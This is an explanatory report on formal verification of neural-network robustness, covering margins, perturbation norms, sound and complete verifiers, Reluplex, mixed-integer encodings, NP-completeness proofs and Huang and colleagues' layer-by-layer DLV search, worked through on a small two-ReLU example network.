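# Formal verification of neural network robustness and worst-case instability

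## What it means to prove a network robust

Formal verification of neural network robustness tries to prove mathematically that no change to an input within stated limits can change the network's decision. Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when researchers showed that accurate image classifiers can change their answers after alterations too small for a person to see. Testing can find such alterations, but a proof has to rule out every one within the limits, including those nobody has tried. A related question is how much the network's output can change in the worst case, whether or not the decision changes.

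Verification of ordinary software often tries to show that a program computes exactly the function its author intended. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers that goal unrealistic for neural networks, because nobody can define mathematically what it means for a picture to show a cat. Researchers can still state narrower properties, of the form "for any input that meets this condition, the output meets that one". *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the two conditions the input specification and the output specification; a verifier decides whether the second always follows from the first. For a robot, the property might be that the network never chooses "right" while an obstacle stands on the right. Robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. It requires only that nearly identical pictures get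 the same label, and part of its appeal is that it needs no definition of a cat.

### Networks, logits and margins

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each entry of the result. This is an affine map, though much of the literature calls it linear. The layer then applies an activation function to each entry. A very common one is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For input a, weights W and constants b, the layer computes ReLU(Wa + b), which becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

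The ReLUs make verification hard. Without them, the layers would collapse into a single linear map, whose smallest value over a box is easy to find from the signs of its coefficients. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of "on" and "off".

A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but this preserves their order and so doesn't change the decision. A margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the decision stays the same as long as all nine are positive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds the subtraction to the network as one more linear layer, so that the outputs are the margins and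 any method that bounds outputs also bounds margins.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLUs:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.5

If ReLU(z1) + 0.5 is the logit of class A and ReLU(z2) is the logit of class B, then g is the margin of A over B. At the input (1, 0.5), z1 is 1.5 and z2 is 0.5, so g = 1.5 and the network chooses A. The first layer is the same as in the worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, but the output here is simpler.

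### The perturbation region

Defining a small change requires a measure of size, called a norm. If one input value rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.4, the ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of the changes to get 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, here 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs being considered, usually all inputs within distance ε of the original in one of these norms. With two input values, the region is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

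The choice of norm matters more for inputs with more dimensions. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by ε, the size of the change is ε in the ℓ∞ norm, 28ε in ℓ2 and 784ε in ℓ1, so a radius means little unless the norm is stated. Choosing the region's size also takes judgement. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, points out that proving robustness within a negligible region is little evidence of a network's real robustness, while a very large region may include inputs so different from the original that the network should change its answer.

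Local robustness is the property that every input in the perturbation region gets the same class as the original:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

An input in the region that the network assigns to a different class is an adversarial example, and one is enough to refute local robustness. Equivalently, the network is locally robust exactly when the smallest value that any margin reaches in the region is positive. This form is easier to compute with because it reduces a question about infinitely many inputs to the sign of one number. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) formulates the problem this way.

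The property concerns a single input, so a proof for one picture of a seven does not cover another. The proof also does not show that the predicted class is correct, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout the region. Kwiatkowska and Zhang therefore compare the decisions in the region with the true label. They also describe the maximal safe radius, the largest ε at which the decision still holds. Any proof gives a lower bound on that radius, and any adversarial example gives an upper bound.

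For the example network and the input (1, 0.5), we ask whether g stays positive when each coordinate may move by up to 0.5, and whether it still does when the limit is 0.6. Individual points are easy to check. For example, the margin is 1.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 2.5 at (1.5, 1). But each square of allowed inputs contains infinitely many points, and a proof that g stays positive must cover all of them.

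### Why failed attacks do not settle the question

An attack is a program that searches the region for an adversarial example. A common one, projected gradient descent, takes small steps in a direction that lowers the margin and, whenever a step leaves the region, moves back to the nearest permitted point. The smallest margin in the region can be no higher than the margin at any point the attack has visited, so an attack gives only upper bounds on the minimum. Proving robustness requires a lower bound above zero. Failed attacks, however many, cannot provide one, because each may have stopped at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Checking every point is also infeasible. Even if each MNIST pixel had only two permitted values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or about 10²³⁶.

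Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks in which this failure is certain to occur. They picked random points inside the perturbation regions of some inputs and trained the networks to misclassify them. They kept the wrong class's score only slightly above the correct one's, because a larger gap made the points easier for attacks to find. They also trained the networks to resist attacks across the rest of each region. Then they ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted point it found. That left 26 networks with 206 real adversarial examples that the attacks did not find. Because these networks are artificial, they don't tell us how often ordinary networks contain such points.

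Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample refutes a certificate but not a figure such as "90% accuracy under this attack", which already allows for failures. Their experiment shows that a network can have weak spots that such a figure barely reflects. They took 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, choosing images that seemed to lie near a decision boundary, and replaced each label with the runner-up class. After adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, they looked for small changes that would bring the original label back. They succeeded on 91.10% of the images whose false label the network had learned. An ordinary attack with the same ℓ∞ radius, 8/255, succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The higher figure is not a failure rate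 for normal images, because the mislabelled images were designed to be vulnerable.

For attacks that paraphrase text, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends that researchers report the search procedure along with any failed attack, and not present the failure as evidence of robustness against every possible change. The advice also applies to attacks on images.

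### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a verifier as never inconclusive. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs an attack and reports "robust" whenever the attack fails is unsound, and it would give the wrong answer on the planted examples above.

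The second term, "complete", has more than one definition. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. The attack program just described is complete by that definition, since it never finds a counterexample where none exists. This report uses the stricter definition, under which a complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample.

A verifier that is both sound and complete can be slow, because exact verification is NP-hard and every known method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Meng and colleagues describe how early tools were sound and complete but were not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time, which was tolerable while networks were small. Later tools mostly gave up completeness. That seems the right choice, because an incomplete verifier leaves some robust inputs without a proof,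 whereas an unsound one can certify inputs that are not robust.

A verifier can be unsound in practice even if its method is sound in theory. At the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2023, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every instance of one benchmark. No competitor had found a counterexample to any of them, so nothing contradicted the result. Zhou and colleagues recount that the proofs were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The 2025 competition included a benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), any claim of a proof on that benchmark probably indicates a bug.

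### Worst-case instability

Worst-case instability is the largest change in a network's output that any permitted change in its input can cause. For a network f and an input x it is

sup ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ over all x′ in the perturbation region,

where "sup", the supremum, is the least upper bound of the values. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, call this quantity maximum sensitivity. Earlier authors had defined sensitivity as an average over inputs, which is good enough for choosing weights or an architecture. It won't do for safety, because an average can be small while one input goes badly wrong. The maximum also makes up for the gaps that testing leaves. Run the network once at the centre of a small box of inputs, and the maximum sensitivity limits how far the output at any other point of the box can lie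 from the result.

Instability concerns how far the output can move, while robustness concerns whether the class can change. In the example network, moving the input from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1) raises g from 1.5 to 2.5. The output changes a lot, but the class is still A, by a larger margin. At (1, −0.24), g is 0.02. Lowering x2 by another 0.02 changes g by only 0.04, but this makes the margin −0.02 and flips the class to B. In a larger network, an input change that added 100 to every logit would count as enormous instability but leave every margin unchanged.

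A limit on how much the output can change can also prove robustness. If the margin at the original input is larger than the most it can fall within the region, the decision holds. In the example, it would be enough to show that g cannot fall by 1.5 or more. Such limits often come from a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. But a large possible change does not disprove robustness, because the margin may be increasing.

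### The two papers by Huang

Xiaowei Huang and three colleagues at Oxford, Marta Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu, released *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* in 2016 and published it in 2017. It aims to decide whether a given image has an adversarial example by exhaustively searching the region around it, layer by layer through the network. The paper defines a decision as safe if no manipulation from a family chosen by the user, such as a scratch or a change of camera angle, alters the class within that region.

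Yujia Huang, Huan Zhang, Yuanyuan Shi, J. Zico Kolter and Anima Anandkumar published *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* in 2021. They wanted to train new networks, rather than check finished ones, so that a quickly computed bound on how much the output can change near each input would be tight enough to certify the decision. Their paper shares no authors with the 2017 paper and does not cite it.

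Other 2021 papers cited as "Huang et al." replace the worst case with a tolerated failure rate. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Pei Huang, Yuting Yang and colleagues, accepts a region if the share of adversarial examples in it is below a chosen limit. Here ε is that share, not the radius of the region.

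## Early methods that encode the whole network as constraints

The first verifiers translated an entire network into equations and inequalities, added the property to be verified, and used a general-purpose solver to check whether any input could violate it. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella did this in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* for a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis. The network had six joint angles as inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. All 141 training examples had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. Pulina and Tacchella considered this range safe and wanted to prove that the network would never predict a position outside it.

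The hidden neurons used the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The solver, HySAT, could not reason exactly about this curve together with the rest of the network, so the method covered the curve with a staircase of boxes. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any stretch of width p. Each box is p wide and p/4 high, and the neuron may output any value in the box. This is a relaxation, a simpler, larger set of possible values that contains the true ones, so if the relaxed network never leaves the safe range, the real network doesn't either.

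The boxes also contain values that the real neuron never produces, so a counterexample may be false. To check one, Pulina and Tacchella ran the real network on the midpoint of the input ranges that HySAT returned. If the real output was outside the allowed range, the network was unsafe. Otherwise they divided p by 1.1 and tried again with smaller boxes.

The network failed the tests for ±0.35 and ±0.55 metres. The narrowest output range proved was ±0.575 metres, 64% wider than intended, and the proof took eleven rounds and about six seconds. For one set of joint angles, the network predicted 0.484 metres when the correct answer was 0.17. Retraining with two of the false counterexamples added to the training data, with correct positions from a simulator, reduced the provable range to ±0.355 metres.

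Even at this size, greater precision made checking much slower. Checking the easy range of ±0.65 metres took HySAT 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and 27 hours with p = 0.005. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives the size of these networks as six nodes, which doesn't match Pulina and Tacchella's own description, but the network is tiny by either count. Ehlers adds that a later group with a stronger solver had difficulty at 26 nodes. The property was also modest, since a programmer can keep an output in range by clipping it, as the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) points out.

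### What the solvers do

A SAT solver works with variables that are either true or false. It receives a list of clauses, such as "p or not q or r", and looks for values that make every clause true. It picks a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and backs up when a clause can no longer be true. Modern solvers also record the cause of each failure as a new clause, so they don't repeat it.

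A linear-programming solver finds real numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and among those it can find the ones that minimize a linear expression. It can't handle an "either/or" condition, and every ReLU contains one. For a ReLU with input z and output y, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines the two. The SAT part chooses one side of each either/or, and the linear part checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once. To prove a property, the user enters its negation. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

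For the example network, with each coordinate of (1, 0.5) free to move by up to 0.5, the constraints are:

0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.5 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

y1 = max(0, z1) and y2 = max(0, z2)

y1 − y2 + 0.5 ≤ 0

The last line requires the margin g to be zero or negative. Since z1 is at least 0.5, the first ReLU is always on and y1 = z1. But z2 can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, so the second is an undecided ReLU, one whose input can be positive or negative within the perturbation region. Many papers call it an unstable neuron. It leaves two cases:

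- If z2 ≥ 0, then g = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2x2 + 0.5. The smallest permitted x2 is 0, so g is at least 0.5.
- If z2 ≤ 0, then g = x1 + x2 + 0.5. In this case x2 ≥ x1 ≥ 0.5, so g is at least 1.5.

The smallest margin is therefore exactly 0.5, which the network reaches at (1, 0), for example. This is positive, so the constraints have no solution and the network is robust in this region. If the coordinates may move by 0.6, x1 can fall to 0.4 and x2 to −0.1. The first ReLU is still always on, and the two cases give 0.3 and 1.3, so the smallest margin is 0.3 and the decision still holds. The same calculation gives a smallest margin of 1.5 − 2ε for any radius ε up to 0.75, where the margin reaches zero.

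One undecided ReLU gave two cases, each an easy linear problem. With 300 undecided ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Reluplex

To avoid most of these splits, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs directly. Its constraints cover every layer at once, whereas Huang and colleagues search one layer at a time.

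The simplex method keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The equations express some variables, called basic variables, in terms of the rest, so the method can change a non-basic variable directly and then recalculate the basic ones. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the method swaps its role with that of a non-basic one, a step called a pivot, and then moves it back within its bounds. This may push another variable out of bounds, which a later step corrects. The search ends with a solution when every variable is within its bounds, or without one when a variable is out of bounds and no permitted change to the others would help.

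Reluplex gives each ReLU an input variable z and an output variable y, and lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, z). It fixes violated bounds first, then repairs a violated ReLU by changing either z or y. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs, which receive x and −x. The network's output is the sum of the two ReLU outputs. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

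1. Every variable starts at 0. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so Reluplex raises the first of these to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks the rule. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second ReLU's input must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as the rule requires.

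The search has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting into cases. On harder problems, repairing one ReLU can keep breaking another. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, with the ReLU on in one half and off in the other. Katz and colleagues chose this limit by experiment. The search always ends because there are only finitely many ReLUs to split.

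After each pivot, Reluplex also uses the equations to narrow the variables' bounds. The narrower bounds often show that a ReLU can only be on or only be off. In the Reluplex experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. If the narrowed bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can undo several splits at once to return to the one that caused the contradiction.

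Katz and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used ordinary floating-point numbers, because exact fractions usually make such calculations at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

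### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier version of the system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The system's developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong left or right turn. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually select the class with the highest logit.

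They first compared Reluplex with five general solvers on eight simple queries, each asking whether one output could reach a given value. With a limit of four hours per query, the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer problems, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each. Every query had a solution, so this comparison did not test whether the solvers could prove that a query has no solution.

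The safety properties did require such proofs. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property applied to, in just under eight hours total. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Those proofs took about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible on-off patterns.

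One property was false. It required the network, after a "weak left" advisory and when the aircraft are far apart vertically, to either repeat that advice or report that the conflict is over. After eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy with the original table, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

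They also tested local robustness in the ℓ∞ norm at five inputs and found that the running time grew steeply with the radius ε. At one input, a proof for ε = 0.01 took 6 seconds, while a proof for ε = 0.1 took four hours. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for ε = 0.025 and found an adversarial example for ε = 0.05. Katz and colleagues also tried to show that nearby inputs give similar outputs everywhere, not just around chosen points. This requires encoding two copies of the network in the same set of constraints, which doubles the number of ReLUs. They succeeded only on small networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the algorithm to convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition.

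### From a triangle to a binary variable

Ehlers took a different route with a solver called Planet. Suppose that the input z of an undecided ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then satisfies three linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against z, they enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. Planet uses a SAT solver to choose which ReLUs are on or off. After setting only some of them, it replaces the rest with triangles and runs a linear-programming solver. If this looser problem has no solution, Planet can discard every way of setting the remaining ReLUs.

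Planet also handled max-pooling, an operation in many image networks that keeps the largest of several values. Ehlers tested Planet on an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes. In under two minutes, it proved that changing the intensity of each pixel by up to 8%, except for pixels near the border, could not turn one picture of a 3 into a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it found no answer in four hours. On 500 queries about colliding vehicles, Gurobi was too slow to be practical until Ehlers gave it the triangle inequalities. It then solved most queries slightly faster than Planet.

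Gurobi can also solve mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A single variable a, restricted to 0 or 1, is enough to encode an undecided ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third lines give y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth lines give y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the four lines would describe Ehlers's triangle. The undecided ReLU in the example has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so its last two lines are y2 ≤ 1.5a and y2 ≤ z2 + 0.5(1 − a). The solver then minimizes z1 − y2 + 0.5, and the minimum is again 0.5.

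Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier on this encoding. Most of their gains came from finding good values of l and u before the main search. They first computed rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through each layer. A ReLU that was always on or always off within these bounds needed no binary variable. They solved linear programs to get tighter bounds only for the remaining ReLUs. They also computed the bounds only for the perturbation region, not for every possible image.

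To measure what each step contributed, they removed one at a time and verified an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image. Going straight to the linear programs took 7.8 seconds, and using bounds computed for all images took 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. Earlier encodings had used −M and M as the bounds, where M is one large number. Going back to this raised the time to 4,598 seconds.

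For this network, Tjeng and colleagues obtained either a proof or an adversarial example for every test image. The network misclassified 4.38% of the images or could be made to do so by a permitted change. The remaining 95.62% is its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the stated ε. Projected gradient descent found failures on only 4.11% of the images. On a network trained for a radius of 0.4, it found failures on 39.22% of images, while the true figure was 48.98%. Checking the full test set at a radius of 0.1 took about ten hours on eight processors.

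Their largest network had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 8/255, the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the network misclassified 72.93% of the unperturbed test images, so this result is better evidence of what the verifier can handle than of how safe a useful classifier would be.

On small MNIST networks, the verifier found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another paper. They also found that the total number of ReLUs did not predict the running time well. In the table below, "adversarial" means adversarial training, and "certified" means that training reduced a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, the measure of error used in training. The figures are averages per image for MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1.

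| Training | Total ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Certified, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Certified by another method, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| Adversarial, two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, yet one took almost forty times as long to verify as the other. The slowest network had only 500 ReLUs, but more than half of them were undecided. Its average verification time is also an underestimate, because the verifier stopped working on an image after twenty minutes.

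### Why verification is NP-complete

Deciding whether some permitted input to a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if every other question in NP can also be translated into it efficiently. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

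Katz and colleagues argued for this by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem that a SAT solver works on, restricted to clauses of three terms. Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the sum can reach m only if a single assignment satisfies every clause, so anyone who could answer the network question quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

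The difficulty is that a network's inputs need not be 0 or 1. If every input is 1/2, the terms in each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1, even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues added a small network to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it accepts every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with

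ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input repairs the translation.

They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as evidence, without showing that it can always be written in a polynomial number of bits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear-programming solver can check in polynomial time whether a violating input exists.

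Their paper also shows that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for simple networks. This is true of networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and of deeper networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

These results describe the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode 3-SAT formulas. They don't predict how long a verifier will take on a particular image classifier. Sälzer and Lange's argument also shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. In practice, a verifier only needs to split the undecided ReLUs, so with k of them it has to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs, however many other ReLUs the network has. The network that Tjeng and colleagues verified in 3.5 seconds per image had an average of 121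 undecided ReLUs, which gives far too many cases to try one by one. Their solver examined only about two nodes of its search tree per image on average, because good bounds ruled out almost all the cases.

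## The 2017 method: searching a region layer by layer

Reluplex and similar tools give a solver equations for every ReLU in a network. Huang and colleagues instead built DLV (Deep Learning Verification), which picks a finite set of points near an image, runs the network on each and checks whether the class changes. If it finds no change, it repeats the search in the next layer with finer steps. Its solver, Z3, chooses the steps and translates points in a hidden layer back into images. Z3 works on one layer at a time, so DLV can handle networks that are far too large to encode whole. The points leave gaps between them, and much of the theory concerns when those gaps are harmless.

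### Regions and manipulations

The activation of an input x in a layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for x, one per neuron. Layer 0 is the input layer, where the activation is the image itself. In the example network, the input (1, 0.5) has the hidden activation (1.5, 0.5), which lists the outputs of the two ReLUs.

The search needs a region ηₖ, a set of activations in layer k that includes the activation of x. The network N is safe for x in this region if every activation in ηₖ leads to the same class as x after the remaining layers have processed it. Huang and colleagues write this as

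N, ηₖ ⊨ x.

If k = 0 and η₀ is a perturbation region around the image, this is local robustness.

Huang and colleagues assume that the region contains only activations that a human would consider close enough to x to belong to the same class. They concede that such a region is difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely. The assumption makes sense for images, but a 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, asks what it could mean in a deeper layer, since hardly anyone can look at a list of hidden values and judge whether it is close to what it should be. In practice, the tool sets the region from numerical parameters, so a "safe" verdict in a hidden layer depends on those parameters, not on human perception.

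Because the region contains infinitely many activations, the method also needs a set Δₖ of manipulations. A manipulation turns one activation into another by changing some or all of its entries. Users can define their own. Each manipulation that the tool generates adds a fixed amount, the span, to some entries, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest unchanged. For d entries there are 3ᵈ − 1 of these, because each entry has three options and at least one must change. For two entries, the eight manipulations are the steps from a grid point to its neighbours, including the diagonal ones.

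Every manipulation defines a box whose opposite corners are the activations before and after the change. For example, the step from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0) defines a box in which x1 runs from 1 to 1.5 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. A set of manipulations is valid at an activation if their boxes surround it. In two dimensions, the four diagonal steps form a valid set, but the two upward diagonals alone do not, because their boxes cover nothing below the starting point. Steps along the axes are also not enough, because their boxes are line segments with no area.

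### Ladders and minimal manipulations

Starting from the activation of x, the search applies one manipulation, then another to the result, and continues until the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call such a chain a ladder. A set of ladders is complete if, at every point, it includes a continuation for each available manipulation, so that the ladders form a tree. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete verifier". The set is covering if the boxes along the ladders cover the whole region.

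The next step is to count the class changes along each ladder. The highest count on any ladder is the region's total variation. If it is zero for a complete and covering set of ladders, the network is safe with respect to the manipulations:

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x.

Two theorems connect this property, which a finite search can check, with safety in the whole region.

**Theorem 1.** If N, ηₖ ⊨ x, then N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x for any set of manipulations Δₖ.

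If every activation in the region has the same class, then so does every activation on the ladders. A class change on any ladder therefore disproves safety in that region.

**Theorem 2.** If N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x and the manipulations in Δₖ are minimal, then N, ηₖ ⊨ x.

A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller ones with a point between them whose class differs from the class at both ends. Every activation in the box of a minimal manipulation therefore has the class of one end or the other. If no ladder contains a class change, both ends of every box have the class of x, and so does everything inside the box. The boxes cover the region, so the whole region has that class.

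The example network shows why minimality is needed. At the input (1, −0.2), the margin is 0.1 and the class is A. A manipulation that subtracts 2 from x1 and 1 from x2 leads to (−1, −1.2), where the margin is 0.3 and the class is again A. But halfway between them, at (0, −0.7), the margin is −0.2 and the class is B. A search that checks only the two endpoints misses this part of class B.

A test for minimality must consider every way of splitting the manipulation, including splits that use steps outside Δₖ. Otherwise a user could make the large step above "minimal" by listing no smaller steps. Minimality is thus an assumption about how the network behaves between the points the search checks, which is close to what the verifier was supposed to prove.

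Huang and colleagues accept that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, so they rely instead on digital images being discrete. Each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a search in steps of one unit would not miss any image. They describe such a search as exhaustive but impractical.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey that reimplements many verifiers, describes the original tool as always complete but sound only if its manipulations are minimal. Meng and colleagues warn that the search can miss violations if its points are too sparse to capture the shape of the output. Katz and colleagues cite this as an advantage of Reluplex, which can rule out irregularities between the points. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that later researchers found that a Lipschitz constant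 can guarantee minimality.

### From one layer to the next

Huang and colleagues try to compensate for the lack of minimal manipulations by refining the search layer by layer. Researchers think that deep networks gradually transform images into a form whose classes a linear classifier can separate. If so, class changes should be easier to find in the deeper layers.

For the results in two layers to be related, their regions must fit together. Let φₖ be the function that layer k computes, and let ψₖ map activations of layer k back to layer k − 1. The regions must satisfy

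ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ).

If ψₖ is the inverse of φₖ, this means that layer k maps every activation in ηₖ₋₁ into ηₖ. Therefore, N, ηₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

A region can be safe even when the deeper region is not, because the deeper region may also contain activations that no permitted input produces. In the example network, if each coordinate of the input (1, 0.5) can move by up to 0.5, the first ReLU outputs values from 0.5 to 2.5 and the second outputs values from 0 to 1.5. A suitable hidden region is the square in which each entry lies within 1 of the original activation (1.5, 0.5). One corner of this square is (0.5, 1.5), where the margin is 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the class is B. The hidden region is therefore not safe, although splitting the undecided ReLU into two cases proved that the input region is. Only the input (1, −0.5) produces this corner, and it lies outside the permitted input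 region.

The manipulations in layer k must also be able to reproduce the effects of those in layer k − 1. A manipulation in layer k − 1 moves the activation in layer k from one position to another. It is refinable in layer k if a sequence of valid manipulations in layer k leads from the first position to exactly the second. If every valid manipulation at every activation in ηₖ₋₁ is refinable in layer k, then Δₖ is a refinement by layer of ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ and ηₖ.

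**Theorem 3.** If Δₖ is a refinement by layer of ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ and ηₖ, then N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

To see why, suppose one step of a ladder in layer k − 1 changes the class. The corresponding sequence in layer k starts in one class and ends in another, so at least one of its steps must also change the class. So if the deeper search finds no change, the shallower search can't find one either.

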